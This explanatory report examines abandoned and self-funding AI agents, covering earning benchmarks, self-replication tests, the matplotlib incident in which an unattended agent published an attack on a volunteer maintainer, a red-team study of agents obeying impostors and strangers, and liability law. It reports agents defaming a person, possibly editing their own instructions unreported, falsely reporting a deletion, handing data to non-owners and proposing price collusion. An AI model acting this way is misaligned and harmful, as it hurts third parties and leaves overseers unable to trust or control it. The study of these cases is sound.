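Luna also had a lot of human help. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs formally employs the workers, monitors Luna's behaviour and can step in over Slack, a workplace chat service. Luna wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, and one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy. etailment adds that Andon Labs had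 to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. An abandoned agent would get none of this help, so it would probably do worse than the shop's losses suggest.

Running a physical shop is a harder test than selling online, where an agent has no lease and need not employ anyone. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is closer to what a self-funding agent would face. In it, models generate their own business ideas and compete to make the most real profit. Together, eight of these businesses had made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Same Day Funeral Programs accounted for $503 of the loss. Translated by Tomorrow, which is in the same trade as the invented translator that outlived its operator, had made one sale and lost $104.

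These eight businesses are only part of the competition, and others may have done better. New businesses run by people also often lose money at first. But unlike the freelance and vending scores, these results measure income from real customers after at least some of the costs, and they are much less encouraging.

### Copying onto new machines

An agent that covers its costs will still stop running if its host shuts it down, unless it can set up a copy elsewhere. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested five models on the abilities this would require, using 20 kinds of task that ranged from obtaining money to keeping a copy running. On 15 of the 20, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine.

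The Institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though in simplified environments. Both reports predate the models of 2026, which would probably score higher.

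An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks may copy itself far less often than that, because every step has to succeed. If copying took four steps and each independently worked 60% of the time, about 13% of attempts would succeed. A laboratory can also easily afford ten attempts, whereas a self-funding agent has to pay for every failure, and each one gives a hosting company another chance to notice it. Only finished copies count in the race between new copies and takedowns that Qu and colleagues describe.

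An agent that rents its model over the internet is easier to copy because only its program, memory and keys need copying, and the new copy can use the same supplier. However, every copy then depends on that one company. An agent that runs its own open-weight model avoids this dependence but needs much more expensive hardware, and so a higher income.

It would be more serious if a company's private model copied its own parameters to outside machines without permission. The agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not try this, but they got into outside systems during a test meant to contain them, so it is less reassuring than before that no case of such copying is known.

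Copying does not solve the money problem either. A copy has its own running costs, and if it sells the same service to the same customers, it may just take income from the original. Suppose an agent earns $200 a week and spends $168, leaving a $32 surplus. If it started an identical copy without finding new customers, the two would still earn $200 but would have $336 in costs.

### Obstacles that tests remove

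In most tests, somebody has solved the hardest administrative problems before the agent starts. The freelancers who supplied most of the Remote Labor Index projects had verified Upwork accounts and had completed an average of 89 jobs there. The agents received the same work without having to open an account, prove who they were or persuade a client to hire a stranger. A company signed Luna's lease and provided its payment card.

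Qu and colleagues expect agents without a legal identity to buy what they need from services that accept cryptocurrency, such as OpenRouter. This may let agents avoid banks, but Allen and colleagues note that researchers still need to establish where decentralised AI services can compete with centralised ones on cost. If the decentralised services cost more, an agent that has to use them will find it harder to break even.

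Account bans would also reduce earnings. Even Fable 5 fails about five of every six freelance projects. A person with that record would get bad reviews and soon struggle to find clients, and a platform might close their account. The Remote Labor Index leaves out these effects, since the next project arrives regardless of how the last one went. The blogging agent also depended on a platform, which paid for its 2,000 posts and could presumably have stopped paying.

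The index also excludes jobs that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession's work. A freelancer has to find out what a client wants, agree on a price and deal with changes of mind. An agent could avoid this by selling finished products such as stock images, but then it would have to guess what people will buy, and the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench were not good at that.

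The index values each project at what a person charged for it, but competition could make those prices irrelevant. Anyone can rent the model that an agent uses, so a client has little reason to pay $200 for work that the same model would do for $20. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7% of digital freelancers said clients had already asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply.

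An agent might still be able to fund itself as prices fall, because it has no rent or groceries to pay for and would only need to charge slightly more than its inference costs. That margin would leave very little to save for weeks when it earned less, though, and the agent would have to keep up with rivals whose operators were still improving them.

Tests include only a little of the fraud an agent would face in practice. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers, but their designers had limited time and nothing to gain from taking the agent's money. Spore.fun's snipers were real traders who changed their methods whenever it was profitable. An agent as easy to persuade as Freysa could lose enough money in an afternoon to cover 13 years of running costs.

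Tests may also underestimate what an agent could earn, because most of them measure honest work. A fraudulent agent doesn't need to satisfy a client, build a reputation or work as well as a professional. In the vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the models agree on a minimum price, then sold below it. Petersson mentioned that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. An operator who still read the logs could notice and stop such behaviour, but if the agent had been abandoned, the people it cheated would probably be the first to notice.

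## Observations of agents left unattended

An operator can leave an agent unsupervised just by ceasing to pay attention to it. The best-documented case of such neglect is that of an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, which is free charting software.

### The matplotlib incident

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers review the changes that strangers propose. Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. The project therefore requires that a person be in the loop for any new code and show that they understand it.

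An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub. Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed crustacean emoji in the account's profile, which suggested OpenClaw, the open-source program for always-on assistants. Shambaugh closed the request on 10 February, citing the rule about human contributors, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

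The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, then wrote a roughly 1,100-word article about Shambaugh, published it on its own blog and linked to it under the closed request. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February and summarises the article as accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

Shambaugh gave his account in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In the second, he explained that he had reserved the task for beginners. He had spent longer describing it and measuring the likely gain than the change itself would have taken him, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and dependent on the particular machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted it from a person either.

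The article still persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly in places where someone had linked to the agent's blog instead of his. Shambaugh, the target of the article, made this count informally, and commenters may not be typical of readers. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It admitted that an AI tool had produced them and retracted the story.

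### Finding the operator

For several days nobody claimed the agent, which kept submitting code to other projects. In his third Shamblog post, Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out false claims, he wanted the operator to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

In one comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers, but it also seemed to name itself as that operator. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it.

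The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. The statement went up on the agent's blog, so its writer evidently controlled the blog. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt.

According to the statement, the agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files. The operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to schedule its own reminders for almost everything and to blog often, so that the operator could follow its work without receiving messages. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no company would see everything it did. If any one of those companies had refused to serve the agent, it could have kept running on the others' models.

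The operator describes supervising it with replies of five to ten words, such as "any blog updates?" When the agent reported a comment on its work, the usual answer was something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. (One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the clauses around it are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".)

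After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. In the statement, the operator doesn't explain why the agent ran for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which was offered only "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account has since become inactive.

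If the statement is true, the agent was neglected but not abandoned, because the operator was reading the blog and could have stopped the program at any time. For most of a week, the agent looked abandoned to everyone else, including Shambaugh, who had a strong reason to find its operator.

### The agent's instructions

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which it supplies to the model with each prompt. The operator and the agent each published a copy of Rathbun's file. The copies match, except that the agent's lacks the last several lines.

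The file describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and push back when people or other AIs try to intimidate it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it instructs the agent not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary this is. The file contains no jailbreak (a contrived prompt for getting around a model's safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone.

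The agent could also rewrite the file. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation to do so, and Rathbun's copy includes a request that the agent tell its user about any change. The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. The agent may have added it without reporting the change, or the operator may have missed the report or written the line and forgotten. None would be surprising with so little supervision.

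Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The 75% covers both the case where the operator wrote a combative file and the case where the agent made the file combative by editing it, and he suspects a mixture of the two. The mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote at least those lines.

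GitHub's timestamps are the best evidence that a program was at work. Shambaugh's analysis shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up, or have researched and written such long posts so quickly. But the timestamps are little help in judging the 20% case, because an operator could have typed "write something about him" in a few seconds, and GitHub doesn't record private messages between an operator and an agent. The full message logs would settle most of the question, but the operator has not published them.

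Whether Rathbun went rogue depends on how much the operator had allowed. Blogging and replying were part of the job, and the operator had told the agent to stop asking. Attacking a named volunteer seems to break the file's one real rule, "don't be an asshole", but that is a vague limit to set on a program. If the operator says afterwards that the article wasn't allowed, a critic can answer that nobody had defined what was.

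### Six agents among twenty researchers

Outsiders can't check most of what Rathbun's operator wrote, but at about the same time, researchers were running similar agents and recording what happened. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe six OpenClaw agents that they placed on chat servers and opened to twenty AI researchers for two weeks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions.

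Shapira and colleagues had researchers try to break the agents. They looked for failures of any kind and did not estimate how often each kind occurs, so their results show what can happen to an agent when determined strangers try to make it fail. A forgotten agent that nobody bothers might run for months without any of these failures.

People also started most of the agents' actions. An OpenClaw agent can act unprompted when a "heartbeat" wakes it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, or when a scheduled job runs at a set time. The team expected the agents to use these features to make steady progress towards their goals, but they rarely did. Even an agent with instructions to act autonomously kept asking its operator what to do next. Bugs may have contributed, since scheduled tasks often failed to run. But even after upgrading the software on 10 February, the team did not see agents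 use heartbeats or scheduled jobs this way without explicit instructions.

Rathbun was busier, probably because its operator had told it to set up reminders for nearly everything. If so, what an abandoned agent does depends heavily on the routines its operator gave it. An agent without routines might only answer messages and check an empty list.

### Obeying people who are not the operator

An agent that still answers messages must determine whose requests to follow. Shapira and colleagues call the person in charge of an agent its owner and everyone else a non-owner. A non-owner asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to run commands, list and transfer files, and hand over emails. The agents complied with most of these requests, even those that had no clear purpose and did not benefit their owner.

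Another researcher told an agent called Ash that a deadline was close and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking. It then supplied the full text of nine. A fourth agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis included the number, along with bank details. (The team had invented the personal data.)

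The agents did resist some attacks. One decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on to other agents. It also ignored fake notices that its safety settings were off and commands hidden in an image. The requests that succeeded looked like ordinary office work but came from somebody who had no right to ask, which may be harder for a model to spot than something that looks like an attack.

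An attentive owner could limit the damage. In one test, a non-owner asked the agent Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed wiping its whole email setup, and the non-owner agreed. Ash reported success, but the message was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the email software by hand. If Ash had been abandoned, it would have stayed without email and kept a false record that it had deleted the secret.

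A different researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post, then rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash removed researchers' names from its memory, showed him what it had removed and eventually agreed to leave the chat server. It said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered whenever somebody wrote to it. An abandoned agent would have no owner to intervene, but Ash's owner ended this with one message. The owner told Ash that the server was its own and that it could kick people out, and Ash replied that it would stay.

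### A stranger becomes the operator

A non-owner can also claim to be the owner. On Discord, the chat service the agents used, anyone can change their display name, but the ID number behind it stays the same. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash compared the IDs and refused to cooperate.

The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions in that channel and accepted the impostor as Chris. It followed instructions to delete the files holding its memory, personality and tool settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord but not on services without a reliable ID.

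Chris was around to discover this and regain control. If an agent's owner has gone, a successful impostor becomes its operator in practice, and an investigator who traces the original launch will find the wrong person. The agent's behaviour might also change sharply without any change in the model.

Ash also obeyed the impostor's instruction to shut down, so a well-meaning stranger might sometimes be able to switch off an abandoned agent by pretending to be its owner. This is a poor substitute for an off switch because it works only on agents that a thief could take over just as easily.

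After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Chris to produce something like the matplotlib article. The researcher gave Ash a made-up story about a dangerous man and told it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and lab members were asking about the message within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. A person had ordered the defamation, as in Shambaugh's 20% scenario, but the recipients could not have known that from the email.

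### Loops that cost too little to notice

Shapira and colleagues also tried four ways of getting agents to work endlessly. They first asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, but it stopped after about three minutes. In the second attempt, each check altered the file Ash was checking. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash correctly warned that it would waste resources, but left the existing programs running.

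In the third attempt, Ash and Flux talked to each other. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code for comparison. It realized its mistake after about six minutes. In the fourth, a non-owner told the two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They continued for at least nine days, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and used about 60,000 tokens.

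That is a long time but a small amount of computing. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 60 cents. The token count may leave out the earlier conversation, which a model rereads before each reply, but even a hundred times as many tokens would cost $60. An owner could easily miss such a charge on a monthly bill.

The heartbeat could cost more than the conversation did. A heartbeat every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. If the model reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and memory each time, it reads 480,000 tokens a day, which costs $4.80 at the same price. A hobbyist would probably notice $144 on a monthly bill, but a company might not. If the agent has nothing to do at a heartbeat, OpenClaw suppresses its reply, so an idle agent can run up this bill without messaging its operator.

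A very large bill is more likely to end the problem itself, because it alarms whoever is paying or uses up the agent's money.

Storage can also run out. A researcher who was not their owner asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember their conversations, and both kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent them emails with attachments, and after about ten emails of roughly 10 megabytes each, the mail server stopped working. The agents had not warned their owner that storage was filling up. On an abandoned agent's machine, accumulated files and email might eventually stop the agent, though nobody has measured how long that would take.

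### What the available counts measure

Nobody has a reliable count of running agents, let alone abandoned ones. The largest figure comes from Moltbook, which had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. A registration shows only that a person or program created an account. The agent may have posted once and stopped, and one person may have registered many agents.

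Some of the supposed agents on Moltbook were people. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the site's activity. He notes that it isn't clear whether those people wrote the posts themselves or prompted a model to write them. The percentage measures activity, so it can't be applied to the 2.6 million accounts. A few very active impostors could have produced half the posts even if nearly all the accounts belonged to real agents that posted little.

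Blockchain registries don't reliably show whether an agent is still running. An entry under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for listing agents, shows only that somebody registered an agent, and it remains after the program stops. It is therefore unclear how many of the 18,000 automatons reportedly registered within days of Conway's launch were actually running. Directories also go out of date. The Grid still listed Spore.fun's original agent as active about six months after it had gone silent.

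Trading in an agent's token is public on token platforms, but it is an imperfect sign of whether the agent is still running. Traders may lose interest in the token of an agent that still posts every hour, or keep trading the token of one whose program stopped long ago. They may also trade tokens that the agent never issued, as Truth Terminal's admirers did.

Scanning the internet for OpenClaw installations would come closer to counting running machines. But it would find only those reachable from outside, so it would miss carefully configured ones and probably overrepresent careless owners. It could show that a machine is running, but not whether anyone has read its messages this year.

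Companies also have "orphaned" agents, which keep running after the employee who set them up has left. Most surveys of these agents come from vendors that sell tools for managing them. Such surveys can show that the problem exists, but their percentages should be read with caution, especially if they count every agent without a recorded owner as orphaned. The record may simply be incomplete, and the team that uses the agent may be watching it closely.

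If all 2.6 million Moltbook registrations were separate agents that were still running, a 1% share without operators would mean 26,000 abandoned agents, and a 20% share would mean 520,000. No available measurement shows which share is closer, and 2.6 million is almost certainly too high a count of separate, running agents.

### Idle operators and absent ones

Better scans would not solve the hardest part of identifying abandoned agents, because abandonment depends on the operator and outsiders mostly see the agent. The available clues are fairly similar whether the operator is watching silently, has lost interest or has died.

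| Clue | Watching silently | Lost interest | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts at regular intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody's card or balance pays the bill | Yes | Yes, until it runs out | Yes, until it runs out |
| Operator logs in to the hosting account | Often | Rarely | Never |
| Operator answers the host's emails | Probably | Perhaps | Never |

The public can see only the first clue. The hosting company can see the others, but a rented server running an agent may look much like one running a website. A model supplier can recognise an agent's requests more easily, but may know nothing about the machine sending them. If an operator rotates suppliers, as Rathbun's did, each supplier sees only part of the activity, and adding up their totals would count the same agent several times.

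A host could make a reasonable estimate of how many of its agents are abandoned by emailing every customer who runs a known agent framework, requesting a reply within 30 days and following up on the silent accounts. The number that never replied would be an upper limit for that host, because some living operators ignore such emails. The deadline would make a large difference. Rathbun's operator took about six days to respond to a public appeal during international news coverage, so a survey that closed after three days would have recorded the agent as abandoned even though its operator was reading its blog.

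Waiting longer for an operator to reply reduces the risk of wrongly counting an agent as abandoned, but can't eliminate it, because operators don't have to answer. For now, outsiders can establish abandonment only one agent at a time, by learning that the operator has died, dissolved or lost access. Confirmed cases give a minimum count, and any higher total is a guess.

Even an operator with full access can misread what an agent is doing. Shapira and colleagues designed their loop tests after a false alarm in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting them to write more.

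## Legal analysis: who answers for an agent nobody controls

No legal system currently gives an AI agent legal personality, the status that lets people and companies own property, owe duties and defend lawsuits. As Qu and colleagues note, liability normally falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated the software. Once an agent is abandoned, each of them may have a plausible argument that someone else caused the harm.

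An invented case helps test those reasons. Owen, a programmer in California, launches an agent in 2024 to buy and resell used camera equipment. He gives it a crypto wallet, and it uses its earnings to pay for its server and model. In 2025 he loses interest and stops reading its messages. In 2026 the agent advertises a set of lenses it does not have. Ruth, who also lives in California and has never heard of Owen, pays $9,000 for them and receives nothing.

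### The launcher

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can no longer plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Owen therefore cannot defend himself by arguing that the agent deceived Ruth on its own. The section's verbs are in the past tense, so it covers him because he built and used the agent in 2024, even if he has ignored it since.

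The section comes from the bill AB 316, whose author announced its signing in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026, early enough to cover Ruth's case. The bill was mostly a precaution. The Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which the defence had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt comes from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

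AB 316 removes one excuse, but it doesn't make Owen liable. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI's behaviour. But the final text lets defendants dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of it was someone else's fault. Owen could argue that nobody in 2024 would have expected a camera-trading program to invent stock, or that a stranger had taken over the agent, the way a researcher took over Ash by posing as its owner.

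Ruth also needs a legal claim, and fraud, the obvious one, is probably a poor choice. She would have to show that Owen knew the advertisement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and he didn't know it existed. A fraud claim would be stronger if earlier customers had complained to him and he had left the agent running.

Negligence is a better description of what he did. Californians are responsible for harm they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property, and it seems careless to leave a program alone for a year with a shop and a wallet. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an adviser at a security company, suggests that giving an agent excessive permissions could itself be evidence of a breach of duty. But Ruth lost only money, and California courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence that causes only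 financial loss. That reluctance would not apply if the agent had sent her a faulty battery that set fire to her kitchen.

Her best claim may be for breach of contract. Under California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person can make a binding contract with a program even if no human reviews the deal. Ruth would need to prove only that she paid for lenses that never came and that the program was trading on Owen's behalf, not that he was dishonest or careless. The lawyers who drafted the model for this act in 1999 regarded such programs as tools of their users, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. Owen's lawyer would presumably argue that programs like this one now act autonomously.

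Ruth's loss is small for a lawsuit. The Senate analysis puts the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, which is more than she lost. She would probably use a small claims court, but she would need Owen's name first.

### European rules on AI and defective products

If Ruth lived in France and the agent sold to European customers, the EU's AI Act might apply. It divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Anyone who uses a system under their own authority is a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

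Owen was arguably both in 2024. Whether he was still a deployer in 2026 is less clear. It depends on whether someone who has forgotten about a program is still "using" it, a case the drafters evidently did not have in mind. Most of the Act's duties also concern high-risk systems. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) quotes the passage that requires "a specific natural or legal person" to take responsibility for these systems, but selling lenses is not a high-risk use. Regulators enforce the Act mainly through fines, which would not get Ruth her money back.

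The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects in their products, including software and AI, even if nobody was careless. However, it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so Owen's agent is too old. Even if the agent were newer, the directive wouldn't cover Ruth's loss, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses.

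The directive could apply to later agents that do other kinds of damage. Suppose a company sells an agent in 2027 and stops maintaining it, and the agent later wipes a customer's family photographs. If the fault came from the lack of a security update that was within the company's control to supply, the company could not escape liability by showing that the fault appeared after the sale.

Under that condition, builders who lock themselves out of their agents, as TEE_HEE's makers did for a week, could argue that a later fault was no longer within their control. A court might answer that an agent nobody can repair was defective from the start. That seems the better view, but no court has yet had to decide. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an agent's code would usually not be liable under it.

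The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue people at fault for harm involving AI. Ruth would have to rely mainly on national contract and tort law, much as she would in California.

### The companies that supply the model and the server

Ruth might prefer to sue a company, which is easier to find than Owen and more likely to be able to pay. Qu and colleagues mention a Florida case in which parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued a chatbot's developers. In 2025 a federal judge let the product liability claim proceed, without deciding whether the developers were liable.

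That company ran its own chatbot for its own users. Owen's agent uses an open-weight model, whose developer has no dealings with Owen or Ruth and can't see what people do with its published files. AB 316 prevents the developer from blaming the AI, but the developer can still argue, probably successfully, that Owen is to blame because he wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to a wallet and stopped watching it.

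The company that runs the agent's model and the company that rents it a server both have a continuing relationship with it, but they are unlikely to owe Ruth anything for a fraud they didn't know about. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their customers post. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host that is unaware of illegal content, but the host can lose that protection if it learns of the content and does nothing.

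Ruth's quickest way to stop the agent is still to complain to its host, since hosting contracts usually forbid fraud. That won't recover her money, which is in the agent's wallet. If she paid in USDC, though, the token's issuer can freeze the funds at a particular address. With a court order, she might get the money frozen before the agent spends it on hosting.

### The token holders

Owen might have financed his agent by selling a token. Buyers of an ordinary memecoin would be in much the same position as Truth Terminal's fans, who could profit from the bot's fame but had no right to direct it. But if the token's holders voted on the agent's goals or spending, they would be doing part of an operator's job.

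A US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has already sued a group of voters like this. The founders of bZeroX, a company that ran a crypto trading service, transferred control of the service to what became Ooki DAO, an organisation whose token holders made decisions by voting. The Commission accused the founders of trying to put the service beyond the reach of enforcement, and sued the DAO for offering illegal trading. It delivered the legal papers through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. The judge wanted the Commission to serve an identifiable token holder as well, so it also served the founders.

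Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment. The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, and therefore as a "person" that could break commodities law, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The judgment shows that a group can be a defendant without having registered as a company. However, it is weaker authority than a contested ruling, and the court did not order any individual voter to pay.

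Another case involving the same service put individuals at more direct risk. Some users sued after a hacker stole about $55 million, and in March 2023 a federal judge in California let them argue that holders of voting tokens were partners in a general partnership, where each partner is normally liable for all the debts. If a court accepted this argument for Owen's agent, Ruth could demand the full $9,000 from any holder she could identify, even someone who had bought $20 worth of tokens and forgotten about them. That would be harsh on the holder, who could not have stopped the agent alone.

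### The heirs

The case changes again if Owen died in 2025 instead of losing interest. His heirs did not develop, modify or use the agent, so AB 316 does not bar them from any defense. In California, as in most common-law systems, creditors claim against the dead person's estate, and heirs don't have to pay its debts out of their own money.

Ruth may be too late even to claim against the estate. California generally allows one year from a person's death to sue over that person's liabilities, including ones that have not yet given rise to a claim. If Owen died in January 2025 and Ruth paid in March 2026, the deadline for suing over his carelessness may have passed before she lost anything. The rule is meant to let families settle an estate and move on, which makes sense if no software the dead person left running is still making deals.

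An heir who finds the agent and keeps it running becomes its operator and is answerable for what it does from then on. An heir who merely inherits the wallet might have to return Ruth's $9,000 if the money is still there, but would not owe her damages. Heirs therefore take on some risk if they take over an agent and very little if they never look for one, which gives them a reason not to find these agents and switch them off.

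The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design project, invites people to write instructions for an agent that would act for them after they die and that no relative or court could override. One participant wanted an agent to retouch their photographs forever. The paper contrasts such an agent with a trust, which depends on living trustees, and notes that the common law limited how long trusts could last because it "feared the dead governing indefinitely". The project has not activated any of these agents. If somebody did activate one, a court could still order living people to stop supplying it, but the court would have no trustee to remove.

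### The accountability gap and the incapacitation gap

In most of these versions of the case, Ruth has someone to sue and somebody can switch the agent off. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, discuss agents for which one or both of these is untrue. They call it an "accountability gap" when no identifiable person or organisation could be held responsible, and an "incapacitation gap" when such a person exists but cannot change or stop the system.

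Owen's agent would fall into the accountability gap if he had launched it under a false name and paid a host that doesn't ask for identification. Ruth would then have only a wallet address. Courts have experimented with serving legal papers by sending a digital token to an anonymous person's wallet, but this doesn't reveal who the person is. The operator in the matplotlib incident also came forward anonymously, so anyone suing for libel would first have had to find out who the operator was.

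The agent would fall into the incapacitation gap if Owen had used his own name but sealed the agent in trusted execution environments on a network of independent machines, with no way to override it. A judge could order him to stop it, but he couldn't comply even if he wanted to.

| | Someone can stop the agent | Nobody can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth can find Owen** | She can seek repayment and an order to shut it down | She can seek repayment, but a shutdown order has no effect |
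| **Ruth cannot find Owen** | A host can shut it down, but nobody repays her | She gets neither, unless someone can freeze the wallet |

Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. It runs on smart contracts that its developers made unchangeable. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and the contracts kept working.

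The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, and six of its users challenged them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a smart contract if nobody can alter it or stop others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

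This decision suggests that a government may need a different statute to act against code that has no owner. It does not establish that nobody answers for unstoppable code, since it interprets a single statute and Pertsev had been sentenced earlier the same year. It also would not help Owen, who can alter his program and close its account with the host. Even an agent that relied on unchangeable contracts would usually need other things that people own, such as servers.

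Hu and Rong overstate their case when they argue that either gap is enough to defeat ordinary regulation, which works by telling somebody what to do. If Owen can't stop the agent but has savings, he can still repay Ruth, and the prospect of having to repay her might have deterred him from sealing it. They themselves cite research showing that the sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its use while they were in force, because the companies around it complied.

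Hu and Rong's own solution is to build limits into the networks that agents run on. They compare this to the barrier between two lanes of a road, which stops a car whether or not the driver knows the traffic rules. For example, a network might cap how much computing an agent can buy. Somebody would have to choose the cap and persuade the network's operators to adopt it, so this approach still depends on finding people and telling them what to do, though perhaps fewer of them. Hu and Rong recognise the danger of giving those people unaccountable power, and want those choices to be transparent and open to challenge.

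### What animal law offers

Lawmakers have long dealt with ownerless animals that roam and cause damage. Kerri Lynn Stone, a law professor in Florida, and Joshua Stone, a lawyer who also works for an AI security company, compare abandoned AI to the Burmese pythons of the Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first few. The snakes multiplied and devastated the native mammals, and Florida has nobody to sue for the damage.

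Stone and Stone write about physical robots such as driverless taxis, but much of their scheme would also work for software. They would license those who invent, make, import or own risky machines. Each machine would carry a tag that leads to its owner, and releasing one without control could be a crime. The owner would also pay a fee in advance. If the owner abandoned the machine, the authorities would use the fee as a bounty for whoever captured it. An owner who disposed of the machine properly would get some or all of the fee back.

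The refund might have changed what Owen did in 2025. A $500 deposit would have given him a reason to spend five minutes shutting the agent down, and under present law he had almost none. A bounty is riskier for software than for snakes because software is so easy to copy. If the reward exceeded the deposit, a hunter could launch worthless agents under false names and profit by catching them.

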